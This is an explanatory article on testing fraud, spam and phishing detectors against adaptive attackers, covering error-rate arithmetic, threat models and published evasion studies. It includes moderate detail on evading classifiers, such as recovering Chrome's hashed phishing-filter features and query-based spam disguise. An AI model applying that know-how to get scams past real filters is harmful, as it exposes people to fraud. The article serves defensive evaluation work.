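# Testing deployed fraud and spam detectors against attackers who adapt

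## What these detectors do and how their errors are counted

A fraud or spam detector scores each call, message or payment and flags it when the score passes a set threshold. Phone carriers, phone makers, mail providers and payment companies all run them. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* reports that Android phones block or flag more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. Fraudsters change their behaviour when a detector stops them, so companies and researchers test detectors by playing the attacker. They place scam calls, send phishing emails (messages that impersonate a trusted sender to steal passwords or money) or attempt fraudulent payments, and count how many get through. To interpret that count, a reader needs to know where the detector sits, what it does when it flags something, and which error the tester counted.

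### Where the detectors sit

The first checks on a scam call take place in the telephone network. Most US voice providers must take part in STIR/SHAKEN, a framework to combat spoofing, in which a caller shows a false number on the recipient's screen. The US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, describes the steps in its *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The provider that puts a call onto the network signs the caller's number and adds a grade of A, B or C for how well it knows its customer and the customer's right to use that number. The recipient's provider verifies the signature and can feed the result into the software that decides whether to block or label the call. The system works only on internet-based phone networks, so some calls arrive without a grade.

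A good grade also doesn't guarantee that the caller is legitimate. Authentication can reveal a faked number to people receiving calls, but the FCC conceded in October 2025 that it "often does not let them know who is calling". A careless provider can also give a spoofed call a high grade, and one FCC commissioner wrote in May 2026 that inconsistent adherence to the framework had left scammers room to operate.

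Caller reputation is a separate network signal, built from the number's history. Carriers, phone makers and app developers collect users' reports and label numbers that are reported often. On Google's Pixel phones, a spam label cuts the answer rate by 34%, according to Google's *What comes next in the fight against unwanted phone calls?* (2025). The labels are wrong often enough that 31% of Americans in a Google survey had missed at least one important call because of one. They are also slow, because scammers switch numbers before enough reports accumulate.

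Once someone answers a call, Google's Scam Detection analyses the conversation live with a model on the phone. It warns the user by sound, vibration and an on-screen message, but does not end the call. According to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, the feature is off by default for calls and on by default for text messages, and it ignores saved contacts in both. A tester who forgets to switch it on for calls, or who calls from a number saved in the phone's contacts, will record misses that don't reflect the model's accuracy.

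Email filters usually act without asking the recipient. According to Microsoft's *Spam confidence level (SCL) in EOP*, the company's mail filter converts each message's spam score into a confidence level, which determines the action. A clean message gets level 1 and normally reaches the inbox. A level 5 message usually goes to the junk folder or quarantine, depending on the customer's policy. Microsoft quarantines messages at level 9, the highest, by default.

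Payment detectors must decide quickly and without a conversation to analyse. Radar, the fraud detector of the payment company Stripe, weighs more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds, according to Stripe's *How we built it*, and produces a risk score from 0 to 99. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* defines a score of 65 or more as elevated risk and 75 or more as high risk. By default, Stripe blocks high-risk payments and allows elevated-risk ones, though merchants can send elevated-risk payments to a human reviewer or require an extra identity check from the cardholder. Merchants can also pause payouts during a review, according to Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*.

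These actions differ in how much they reveal to the attacker. A blocked payment fails immediately. To the sender, a phishing email in a junk folder looks much like one the recipient ignored. Scam Detection beeps at the start of a call and during it to tell both parties that it is running, so a scammer at least learns that there is a detector.

### Counting the errors

At a given threshold, a detector has a detection rate, the share of fraudulent items it flags, and a false alarm rate, the share of legitimate items it flags. Precision, the share of flagged items that are fraudulent, measures how far to trust a warning. It also depends on how common fraud is in the traffic.

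Suppose a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% screens 1,000,000 calls, of which 1% are scams. It catches 9,000 of the 10,000 scam calls and misses 1,000. It also raises false alarms on 1% of the 990,000 legitimate calls, or 9,900. The phone owners therefore receive 18,900 warnings, of which 9,000 are correct. Precision, the share of warnings that are correct, is only 47.6%, even though the detection and false alarm rates both look good.

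In general, if *p* is the share of traffic that is fraudulent, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate:

precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When fraud is rare, false alarms make up most of the denominator. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, worked through nearly the same example for a defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets through 99% of legitimate interactions. With attacks at 1 in 1,000 interactions, precision was 8.3%, or about eleven false alarms for every attack stopped. With attacks at 1 in 10,000, the same defence had a precision of 0.9%.

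Real payment traffic falls near the middle of that range. Stripe put fraud at roughly 1 in every 1,000 payments in 2023 and said that Radar wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate ones. At those rates, about 47% of blocks would be correct if the detector caught 90% of fraud (an assumed number). That is roughly the same precision as in the phone example, despite a false alarm rate ten times lower, because payment fraud is ten times rarer than the scams in that example.

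The same arithmetic applies to Google's 10 billion, which counts flags on suspected items. Nobody can work out how many were scams without knowing the precision.

Accuracy, the share of all items that a detector classifies correctly, is misleading here. The detector in the phone example classifies 98.9% of calls correctly, but a detector that never flags anything would score higher, at 99%.

The false alarm rate also depends on the legitimate traffic in the test. Real customer service calls mention payments, identity checks and deadlines, and so do scams. In *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025), a laboratory system flagged a genuine call when the agent said "payment" while discussing a change fee, before the context was clear. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) tested a laboratory system on 76 harmless conversations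 written to open the way scams do. The system raised 5 false alarms, a rate of 6.6%, and the main cause was wrong-number chats that continued. The paper calls 6.6% a realistic upper bound for deployment. That seems too low for an upper bound from such a small sample, since the confidence interval extends to 14.5%, although most everyday conversations look much less like scams than these did. Testers need the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic to compute precision, and they need the harder set to learn which customers false alarms will affect.

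A third rate, the evasion rate, is used in tests where someone alters fraudulent items to get them past the detector. It is the share of items caught in their original form that pass after the change. Suppose a filter catches 900 of 1,000 phishing emails, and an attacker rewrites those 900 so that 180 now pass. The evasion rate is 20%, while the detection rate over the whole batch has dropped from 90% to 72%. The same test produces both numbers, so comparing an evasion rate from one study with a drop in detection from another is misleading.

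Some of those 180 emails may no longer work as phishing. An attacker can get almost any message past a filter by removing the request for a password, but the message is then no longer fraudulent. An evasion is valid only if the changed item would still serve the attacker's purpose, and an evasion rate that includes invalid ones overstates the danger.

A correct flag does not always prevent harm. Ho and colleagues count a defence as successful only if the harmful action does not happen, so a warning fails if it arrives after the victim has sent the money or if the victim ignores it. They also ask for a comparison group with no defence, because some targets would have refused anyway.

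### Moving the threshold

An operator can catch more fraud by lowering the detector's threshold, but this also causes more false alarms. The table continues the example of a million calls, 10,000 of them scams. The rates in the top and bottom rows are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Scams caught | Scams missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
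| Low | 97% | 5% | 9,700 | 300 | 49,500 | 16.4% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 7,000 | 3,000 | 990 | 87.6% |

Going from the middle row to the low one catches 700 more scams but adds 39,600 false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a flag does. A false alarm that prompts someone to call the bank back before a large transfer is a small nuisance, but one that blocks a call from a hospital may do serious harm.

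SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source email filter, is a simple example of this choice. It tests each email against a list of rules, adds up the scores of the rules that match, and marks the email as spam if the total reaches a threshold. The default threshold is 5.0, which Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* describes as "quite aggressive", suitable for a single user but too low for an internet provider filtering everyone's mail. In an older release, Apache tuned the rule scores to produce about 1 false alarm per 2,500 legitimate messages (0.04%) at that default. The reason for such caution, according to jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy*, is that most people mind losing a real email far more than seeing a spam one. The page plots both kinds of error against the threshold and advises choosing a point where false alarms are much rarer than missed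 spam.

Payment companies now adjust the threshold for their customers. According to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, merchants can choose between maximum protection, maximum revenue and a balance of the two, and Stripe is phasing out the older block rule based on the single risk score. Another control automatically tightens the threshold when a merchant comes under attack and relaxes it afterwards. This complicates testing, because a burst of test fraud might trigger the tighter threshold, and the tester would then measure a stricter detector than a patient fraudster would face. Stripe also alters the reported score on a small subset of payments to measure its models, so a single score is not perfectly reliable.

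A detection rate reported without a threshold or false alarm rate is close to meaningless, because any detector can reach 100% by flagging everything.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The simplest way to test a detector is with a fixed scenario set, which is a group of test cases written before the test and not changed in response to the detector. Say a tester writes 50 scam calls, plays them to a phone, and gets a warning on 45. The detection rate for the set is 90%. Now suppose a scammer tries the same 50 calls on their own phone and then uses only the five that draw no warning. The detector gives no warning on any of the scammer's calls, at least until the phone's maker updates it. This scammer is an adaptive attacker, one who changes the attack using knowledge of the detector or its responses. Picking out the five scripts took no skill, and a more capable attacker would rewrite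 the other 45.

The 90% was correct as a measurement. It describes scammers who use those 50 scripts in equal proportion and never learn which ones work.

A red team can run either kind of test. Red teams are people or programs authorised by a system's owner or a tester to attack the system and find its failures. Calling a group a red team gives little indication of how hard it tried. Ho and colleagues propose that trained operators act out scripted attacks on participants over real phone and video channels. This makes the test more realistic, but it is still a fixed scenario set if the operators keep to the script. In the same paper, Ho and colleagues separately recommend trying new attacks against a fixed defence, because attackers will adapt once they learn what a system checks for.

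Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the detector's internals, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) takes to include the training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no such access but may still be able to submit items and see the results. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design without its learned parameters. White-box tests are meant to find the worst case, while black-box tests are closer to the situation of most real fraudsters. A black-box attacker can still adapt, as the scammer with five working scripts did without knowing anything about the model. NIST wants defences tested against strong adaptive attacks and notes that researchers have repeatedly published defences that passed weak tests and then failed against better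 ones.

### Three kinds of test target

Published evasion rates come from tests on products in use, open-source filters and laboratory models. Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested all three in *Next-Generation Phishing*. They used a language model to reword phishing emails, then ran the original and reworded versions through Gmail's spam filter, the commercial product Proofpoint, the open-source filter SpamAssassin and three simple classifiers they had trained themselves. Every detector was less accurate on the reworded emails.

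Products in use are the most important targets to test, but outsiders have the least control over them. When Afane and colleagues tested Gmail, they could only send emails to test accounts and record whether each one landed in the inbox or the spam folder. The company can change the model or the threshold from one day to the next. If a product also uses signals that the test does not reproduce, such as the sending account's history, part of the result reflects the tester's account rather than the wording of the email.

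Anyone can read the rules of an open-source filter such as SpamAssassin and repeat a test of it, so attacks on it can be close to white-box. But its error rates vary with the threshold and with which groups of rules an administrator has switched on, so a message that gets past one installation may not get past another.

Laboratory models allow the most detailed experiments but support the weakest claims about the outside world. Afane and colleagues trained their three classifiers on other portions of the same email collections they used for testing, an advantage no deployed filter has. The gap between test and real conditions is wider for speech. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) describes a phone-scam detector built on scripted dialogues and synthetic voices. The paper acknowledges that its benchmark does not fully capture interruptions, background noise, regional accents or changing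 scam tactics, among other limitations. The model ran faster than real time on the test hardware, but this does not show that it would on a phone.

Attacks developed against one target sometimes work on another, an effect known as transfer. NIST records that researchers got past Proofpoint's email protection by training a copy of its model and applying what they learned to the real system. A laboratory result can therefore be a good reason to suspect a weakness in a product, but only a test on the product can show how large the weakness is.

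## Deciding what the test attacker knows, can change and may try

Before testing a detector, a tester has to describe the attacker in what security researchers call a threat model. For fraud and spam, the threat model specifies four things: what the attacker knows about the detector, which parts of the call, message or payment the attacker controls, what feedback the attacker gets from each attempt, and what resources each attempt takes. The same detector can look strong or weak depending on the threat model, so an evasion rate published without one is hard to use.

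### What the attacker knows

The labels "white-box" and "black-box" describe an attacker's knowledge only roughly. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers on machine learning security and found that some used "white-box" for an attacker who has the training data and others for one who doesn't. It recommends stating whether the attacker's knowledge of each component of the system is perfect, limited or zero.

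The components matter because the model is rarely the whole detector. Facebook's spam defence, which the same paper describes, has four layers that check first for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for abnormal behaviour, and finally for prohibited content. Researchers usually attack a content classifier like the one in the last layer, but a spammer has to get past all four.

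What an attacker can learn also depends on where the detector runs. If it runs on a company's servers, outsiders can only submit items and watch what happens. If it runs on the user's device, an attacker can install it, take it apart and try as many items as they like without anyone noticing.

Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, attacked a product in use, the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser. The filter added up weighted scores for features of a web page, such as its address and its words, and treated the page as suspicious if the total reached 0.5. Google had disguised the features by hashing them, which turns each one into a code that nobody can directly reverse. The researchers hashed large collections of ordinary text and looked for matching codes. Within about a dozen hours they had recovered 815 of the 1,009 features, enough to read 84.8%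 of the scoring rules in full. They then altered 100 real phishing pages, and all 100 got past the filter. Removing about three features was enough on average, and no page needed more than five. When a page scored low on the device, Chrome did not request a closer check from Google's servers.

Google later added a second model to Chrome that examines a picture of the page. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, found that the 2016 method still worked on the older filter. They also extracted the new model and altered 135 phishing pages that it had caught, all of which then evaded it. Simple defences caught most of the altered pages, but this does not show that the defences would withstand an attacker who builds new pages against the defended model.

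WhatsApp's Scam Alert, which Meta announced in August 2026 with a limited beta release, raises the same issue for messages. Once a user turns it on, a model on the phone examines messages from people outside the user's contacts and shows a warning in the chat if it classifies one as a likely scam. Google tried to hide its filter's features, whereas Meta publishes its model's weights, the learned numbers that determine the output, so that outsiders can verify that the model checks only for scams. Meta also records every version on a public ledger before any phone receives it. A tester of Scam Alert should therefore assume that the attacker knows the model perfectly. This would be sensible even if Meta didn't publish the weights, since every phone with the feature holds a copy.

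Before the beta, Meta asked outside researchers to stress-test the system. Some received an early version of the app to confirm that no message content left the phone, and others received the model's weights to confirm its purpose. As Meta describes them, neither task measured evasion, and the announcement gives no detection or false alarm rate. Meta does plan to expand its bug bounty, a programme for outsiders who report flaws, so that researchers can try their own inputs and report ways the model "can be systematically evaded".

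Outside testing is especially useful here because Meta sees little of the evasion. To protect privacy, it receives only approximate totals of how many warnings appeared and how users responded to them. A scam that draws no warning isn't counted in these totals, so Meta learns of it only if the user reports it.

### What the attacker controls

A scam caller chooses the script but not whether the victim has saved the number, and a card thief chooses the amount and the shop but not the cardholder's spending history. Tests go wrong when the tester edits the data a model receives instead of the item that the data describes. For example, a tester can easily change the age of a phishing site's domain from one day to five years in a spreadsheet, but no phisher can do that to a real domain. Payment data has many such constraints.

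Realistic limits on the attacker can make the measured effect much smaller. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) attacked laboratory detectors of phishing websites with changes that a phisher could easily make. The detectors' performance fell by 3–10%, and the most realistic changes had no clear effect on some of them. The difference from the Chrome test, where every page passed, probably has several causes, but an obvious one is that the Chrome researchers knew which features to remove.

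### What feedback the attacker gets

Attackers can get most of their feedback from accounts they own. A spammer can open a mailbox with the target provider and see which folder each test email lands in. Scam Alert doesn't show its warning to the sender, but a scammer can message a second phone and read the warning there. The app also offers a log of what the model flagged, whether a warning appeared and which version of the model was running. Meta intends the log for users and researchers, but scammers can use it just as easily.

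Operators can make feedback slow or ambiguous. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a commercial phishing detector whose verdicts an attacker can see only by subscribing to the product, visiting the phishing page and waiting for the company to add it to a blocklist. At Facebook, spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them. The company may ban the account, remove the post, demand proof that the user is human, or wait, and the same post may get a different response on another day. The check for automation also stops anyone who sends many variants in a short time.

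An attacker also learns more from a numerical score than from a yes or no, because the score can reveal that a change helped even when the item is still flagged. A tester who gives the test attacker scores that no real attacker would see will overstate the danger. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports a similar overstatement for commercial image-recognition services. Earlier papers had claimed success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks were less effective on the real services.

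### What an attempt costs

Some attempts are cheap, such as registering an altered phishing address, which costs about $12 a year according to Sabir, Babar and Gaire (2020) in *An Evasion Attack against ML-based Phishing URL Detectors*. Others use up something harder to replace, such as a stolen card that the bank cancels after a suspicious payment. Testers usually express the limit on attempts as a query budget, the maximum number the attacker may make.

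CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* describes a 2021 contest in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same in a browser but scored below 0.1 on each of seven models set up for the contest. Four teams succeeded on every page and model, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Submitting all ten pages to all seven models once took 70 queries, so the lowest total was equivalent to fewer than five complete submissions.

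Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the submission records and found that the teams' query counts were a poor guide to how long they took. The one-person team in third place finished on day 12, while the two-person winning team finished on day 42, the last day of the contest. The fourth-placed team probably automated most of its 9,982 queries and spent little human effort on them. Calendar days exaggerate the winners' work, because they deliberately waited to see how others scored. Even so, a tester who only counted queries would have called the slowest team the most efficient. The budget for a test should include working hours as well as attempts.

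### The early theory

Researchers had put costs and feedback into mathematical form by the mid-2000s. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which both players have costs. The filter's owner loses something with every missed spam and loses much more with every false alarm. The spammer gains an amount Δ*U* when a message that the filter would have caught gets through, and pays a cost *W*(*x*, *x*′) to change message *x* into *x*′. The spammer therefore changes a message only if

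min *W*(*x*, *x*′) < Δ*U*,

where the minimum is over all versions *x*′ that pass. If the cheapest disguise would ruin the sales pitch, the spammer doesn't bother.

Their filter added up scores much as SpamAssassin does, with one score for each word. To get through, the spammer had to find the easiest set of changes that brought the total down far enough. The filter's owner could then work out, for each innocent-looking message, which spam messages a rational spammer would have turned into it. If those were common enough, the improved filter flagged the message.

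Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters in the laboratory on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, that filter missed all 481. An improved filter missed 93 and raised no false alarms.

This recovery depended on the generous assumption that each side knew the other's costs and the spammer knew the filter exactly. Over many rounds, the word-adding version of the game did not settle down. Words the spammer added in one round became suspicious in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and then they became useful again.

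In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, sends variants to a test account, and sees only whether each gets through. The attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the filter, only to find a passing message that serves its purpose almost as well as any other passing message could. The number of queries it uses must grow no faster than polynomially with the size of the problem.

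If a filter adds up word weights and every word change counts equally, an attacker who can test messages against it can provably disguise spam using at most twice as many changes as the best possible disguise. The attacker starts with a message that passes and compares it with the ideal spam. They then undo the differences one at a time, or replace two changes with one new one, as long as the message still passes. The guarantee applies once no such step is left. It holds even though working out which words affect the filter can be computationally intractable.

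They then simulated the attack on two laboratory filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. More than half the time, the disguise needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum. Against one filter, an attacker choosing from 23,000 dictionary words made a median of 261,000 queries, which would take about six months at one test email a minute. Against the other, an attacker choosing from 1,000 random words made a median of 9,000, or about six days at the same rate. These medians leave out the runs in which the attacker never found a starting point, which were 16% for one filter and 28% for the other.

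Lowd and Meek noted that a spammer with some knowledge of the subject could succeed with far fewer queries, for example by guessing which words make an email look legitimate. They did not answer how well the attack would work against a filter whose owner retrains it often.

### Whether real attackers use gradients

Later research focused on a more powerful method that requires access to the model's internals. The attacker calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the score, then makes the most helpful changes and repeats the process. Miao and colleagues attacked Chrome's image model this way. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers seldom use gradients because guessing takes less effort and works well enough.

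Their best evidence comes from a security company's deployed detector, which examines images of web pages. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, for analysts to check. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be deliberate evasions. On 25 of the 100, the phishers had restyled the company's name, on 23 they had blurred the logo, and on 20 they had cropped it. Another 16 had no company name at all. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades, and none of them requires computing a model's gradients.

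The sample has a serious gap, though, because the analysts only received pages with an uncertain score. If a gradient attack produced a page that the detector confidently passed, the analysts would never have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) also admit that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page how its maker arrived at it. When they presented the paper at a conference, their closing answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

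Other evidence supports the same conclusion but does not fill the gap. *CrawlPhish* measured cloaking, in which a phishing site hides its real content from automated scanners. The share of phishing sites using it rose from 23% to 34% over the study, and the tricks exploit how scanners behave rather than how a model calculates its score. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed well-known "real-world" attacks on machine learning and found that many involved no malicious attacker or no real harm. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for network intrusion detectors, but cites Apruzzese for it and adds no new cases.

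It seems safe to conclude that simple evasion is common and that a test without it is incomplete. It is much less certain how rare gradient attacks are. The argument also depends on what skilled work cost attackers in 2022, so better tools would weaken it.

Gradient attacks are still useful as tests, most clearly for models on users' devices, where the attacker can get everything the method needs. They can also stand in for a patient attacker who knows less. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection about real attackers by noting that someone without gradients could try random changes and keep the best ones. That attacker would progress in much the same way, but more slowly.

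A detector that survives a gradient attack may still be weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine published defences for image classifiers and got around seven, after finding that some defences made the gradient useless to the attacker without fixing the underlying weakness. A sensible tester starts with low-effort tricks, adds gradient attacks if an attacker could obtain the model, and reports the two results separately.

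### Counting valid evasions

Suppose a tester has 200 scam messages and the detector catches 160 of them. The tester rewrites those 160, and 80 now pass. The raw evasion rate is 80/160, or 50%. But only 50 of the 80 still carry the fraudulent request. In the other 30, the rewriting removed the request or made it too vague for the recipient to act on. The valid evasion rate is 50/160, or about 31%.

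Dividing 50 by 80 instead would give 62.5%, which measures how well the rewriter preserves the scam. For recipients, the relevant figure is the number of working scams that get through, which rises from 40 out of 200 to 90 out of 200 (the 40 that always passed plus the 50 valid rewrites).

Whoever rewrote the messages should not judge whether they still work, since an attacker who wants a high score has a reason to be generous. The company that owns the detector has a reason to be too strict. In the 2021 contest, a program checked that each altered page still looked the same in a browser. This check is easy to run and consistent, but a page can look right even if its form no longer sends the password anywhere. For messages, a fraud investigator can judge whether the request and a way to comply with it are still there. People similar to the intended victims are better judges of whether the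 message would still convince anyone, because experts may see through it too easily.

A judge can also be too strict and reject real evasions, particularly in scams that unfold over several messages. A friendly text with no request may look harmless but still be the opening of a scam if the request comes a week later, so the judge should see the whole planned conversation.

The tester should write down what counts as valid before the test and have two people judge the messages independently, without knowing which ones passed. If one judge accepts 50 of the 80 messages and the other accepts 60, the valid evasion rate is 31% by the first judge's count and 37.5% by the second's. Mixing in some of the original scam messages helps to show which judge is too strict, because rejecting an original is always a mistake.

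## Running fixed scam scenarios on phones and networks

Once a tester has described the attacker, the simplest test is to write a set of scam calls and texts, send them to phones that people can buy, and record what happens. This tests the whole product, including the carrier's filtering and the phone maker's default settings. But it is easy to get wrong, because the tester controls only part of the detector's input.

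### Setting up a test on phones

The tester chooses the phones and records each one's model, operating system and app versions, because two phones of the same brand can run different detectors. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, Pixel 9 and later phones analyse calls with Gemini Nano, while older Pixels use other models. Outside the US, the feature works in only twelve countries and only on the Pixel 9 and later. If a tester placed scam calls to a Pixel in Brazil, where the feature is unavailable, they would all be recorded as misses even though the model never analysed them.

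Similarly, if a phone updates itself halfway through the test, the result is an average of two products. Results also go out of date quickly. In October 2026 Google expanded Android's scam protections, including a feature that hangs up on bank impostors (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*). It announced more changes on 1 December (Lee and Farafonova, 2026, *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android*).

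Testing a phone on its default settings measures the protection a buyer gets without changing anything, but it leaves out protections that users have to switch on. To measure the phone's full protection as well, a tester can run the scenarios again with every protection on and report both results.

The carrier may block some scams before they reach the phone and label others, so a tester who looks only at the phone can't tell whether the carrier or the phone caught a scam. If the carrier blocks the obvious scams, the phone is left with the harder ones, and its detection rate looks worse than it would on another network. If the carrier supplies the labels, the phone looks better than it is. Testing every phone on the same carrier makes the comparison fairer, but the result holds only for that carrier.

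The sender's number can matter more than the words. If people have already reported it, a detector may flag every call from it, and the tester will overestimate how well the detector recognises scams. A new number has no such history, much like the number of a scammer who has just switched, but it doesn't stay new for long. The tester should use several numbers and vary the order of the scenarios, so that the later ones don't all come from a number with a bad record.

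Old scam texts are often easier to catch, since they may already be on blocklists or in the detector's training data. But a dead link can make a text harder to catch, because a filter that checks the linked page finds nothing there. The tester can substitute a harmless page for safety, but a filter that inspects the page would then correctly let the message through.

For each call or text, the tester records whether the system blocked it, labelled it, warned the user or did nothing. If a warning appears during a call, the tester also notes when. Suppose that of 20 scam texts, 6 never arrive, 5 go to the spam folder, 4 reach the inbox with a warning and 5 reach it without one. The detection rate is 75% if warnings count and 55% if they don't. The tester also needs to confirm that the missing texts were sent and that the detector was running.

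Each test needs legitimate controls that resemble the scams, such as real delivery notices and bank fraud alerts, sent from similar numbers. Repeating each scenario shows whether the detector responds consistently. Testing the phones in parallel is better than testing them one after another, because repeats don't remove differences in season or traffic.

### Scam texts sent through real networks

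Timko and Rahman followed much of this procedure in *Commercial Anti-Smishing Tools and Their Comparative Effectiveness Against Modern Threats* (2023). In May 2022 they sent 20 smishing texts (phishing by SMS) and 20 legitimate texts through five bulk-messaging services, five US carriers and ten filtering apps, all of which were products in use. They had gathered the scam texts over the previous two months, mostly from a public website they set up to collect them, and a security expert checked them. The legitimate texts came from an existing research collection. Volunteers received the messages on their own phones and sent back screenshots.

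Testing every combination would have taken 10,000 texts (5 × 5 × 10 × 40), so the researchers varied one stage at a time. They sent the texts through each bulk service to T-Mobile phones, then through Twilio alone to each carrier, and finally to each app on T-Mobile phones. Everything Twilio sent to Verizon arrived, so Twilio was not blocking any of the texts itself, and the other carriers must have blocked the ones that went missing on their networks.

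Verizon blocked none of the scam texts, AT&T blocked 25%, MetroPCS and Mint Mobile 30% each, and T-Mobile 35%. No carrier blocked a legitimate text. Two of the bulk services also stopped about half of the scam texts that T-Mobile would have let through, while the other three stopped none.

T-Mobile's filtering left 13 scam texts for the apps to catch. Six of the ten apps caught none. The three that caught the most differed greatly in what they did to legitimate texts:

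| App | Scam texts caught, of 13 | Legitimate texts blocked, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Robokiller | 8 | 20 |
| TextKiller | 7 | 17 |
| Nomorobo | 5 | 0 |

Nomorobo had the best overall result, but Robokiller would have ranked first if the test had included only scam texts. Saving the sender's number as a contact moved its messages from Robokiller's spam folder to the inbox, which suggests that the app was mostly filtering unknown senders. The scam texts that Robokiller let through all linked to websites that had gone offline. The test used only 13 scam texts, so the differences in detection among the three apps could be due to chance.

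Timko and Rahman counted a text as caught only if the product blocked it, moved it out of the inbox or identified it as phishing. Texts that an app marked as "unverified" but left in the inbox counted as misses. The blocking rates also leave out account suspensions. Three of the bulk services suspended the researchers' accounts within 48 hours. All the texts had gone out by then, but a scammer planning a longer campaign would have needed new accounts. If the suspensions had come earlier, a careless tester might have mistaken them for effective filtering.

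These results are more than four years old, and researchers still rely on them. Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues reviewed 119 papers in *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) and cited the 2022 test as their evidence that commercial tools are not robust enough.

In a newer test, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent spam and legitimate texts from a newly registered SIM card to real phones running three other filtering apps at their default settings. They confirmed that each text arrived, noted by hand whether the app flagged it, and published the app versions, phones and settings.

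| App | Phone | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | Samsung Galaxy A52 | 92.0% | 4.1% |
| VeroSMS | iPhone 15 Pro Max | 76.4% | 13.0% |
| SMS Shield | iPhone 15 Pro Max | 72.6% | 7.9% |

These apps did much better than most apps in the 2022 test, but the two tests used very different messages. Salman and colleagues counted any unsolicited text as spam, including ordinary advertising, and drew on collections dating back to 2012. Some of those collections have been public for years, so the apps' developers could have trained on them. Spam also made up about half of the test messages. In an inbox where only 5% of texts are spam, Mezo's rates would give a precision of about 54%.

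They also tested three online services built for email or general text, using each company's recommended threshold. Plino caught 83% of the spam but flagged 65% of legitimate texts. OOPSpam caught only 31% of the spam but flagged only 0.5% of legitimate texts. Spam Hunter caught 15% of the spam and flagged 8% of legitimate texts, so caution alone can't explain its poor detection rate.

### Leviathan's comparisons for Google

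Google has paid the security company Leviathan Security Group for several comparisons of Android phones and iPhones. Leviathan's *2023 Mobile Platform Scam & Phishing* (2023) had two phases. In the first, testers compared the phones' security features and tried some of them. For example, they opened a known phishing page on each phone, and all four browsers showed a warning.

In the second phase, the testers moved one phone number among the four phones, keeping it on each for 30 days. They chose a number that already received many scam calls and texts. The phones were on T-Mobile with factory settings, and the testers left T-Mobile's optional scam blocking off. They logged the calls and texts that came in rather than writing scenarios.

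| Phone, in order of testing | Calls received | Calls flagged | Share of calls flagged | Texts received | Texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnePlus 11 | 81 | 53 | 65% | 11 | 3 |
| Google Pixel 7 | 91 | 59 | 65% | 13 | 4 |
| iPhone 14 | 212 | 68 | 32% | 37 | 0 |
| Samsung Galaxy S23 | 200 | 19 | 9.5% | 53 | 15 |

The percentages are shares of all calls, not detection rates, because the testers did not determine which calls were spam. Some may have been personal or business calls for the number's previous owner. The testers also counted repeat calls from the same number separately. The iPhone flagged more calls than either the OnePlus or the Pixel. If each phone had received exactly 80 scam calls and every flag had been correct, the detection rate would have been 85% for the iPhone and 74% for the Pixel, reversing their order. These assumptions are invented, but the published counts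 don't rule them out.

Differences in timing and location weaken the comparison further. The OnePlus and the Pixel were in California, while the iPhone and the Samsung were in Maryland. Calls also rose between May and July, when the later phones had the number, and more than doubled between the Pixel's turn and the iPhone's, so nobody can separate the effects of phone, place and season. The dates are also hard to reconcile. Leviathan Security Group says the four 30-day periods followed the feature tests, which ended on 17 April, but the phase finished on 13 July, leaving 87 days for periods that should have taken 120.

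Keeping all four phones in one town and moving the number every few days would have spread the seasonal increase more evenly. The testers could also have listened to and classified the calls without knowing which phone had received them.

The source of the labels is uncertain too. According to the feature comparison, carriers may change the caller ID on an iPhone to show suspected spam, so some of the iPhone's 68 flags may have come from T-Mobile. The iPhone's text results are less ambiguous, since it flagged none of the 37 texts. Its Messages app showed when a sender was not in the user's contacts and offered a way to report junk, but it did not assess whether the text was a scam.

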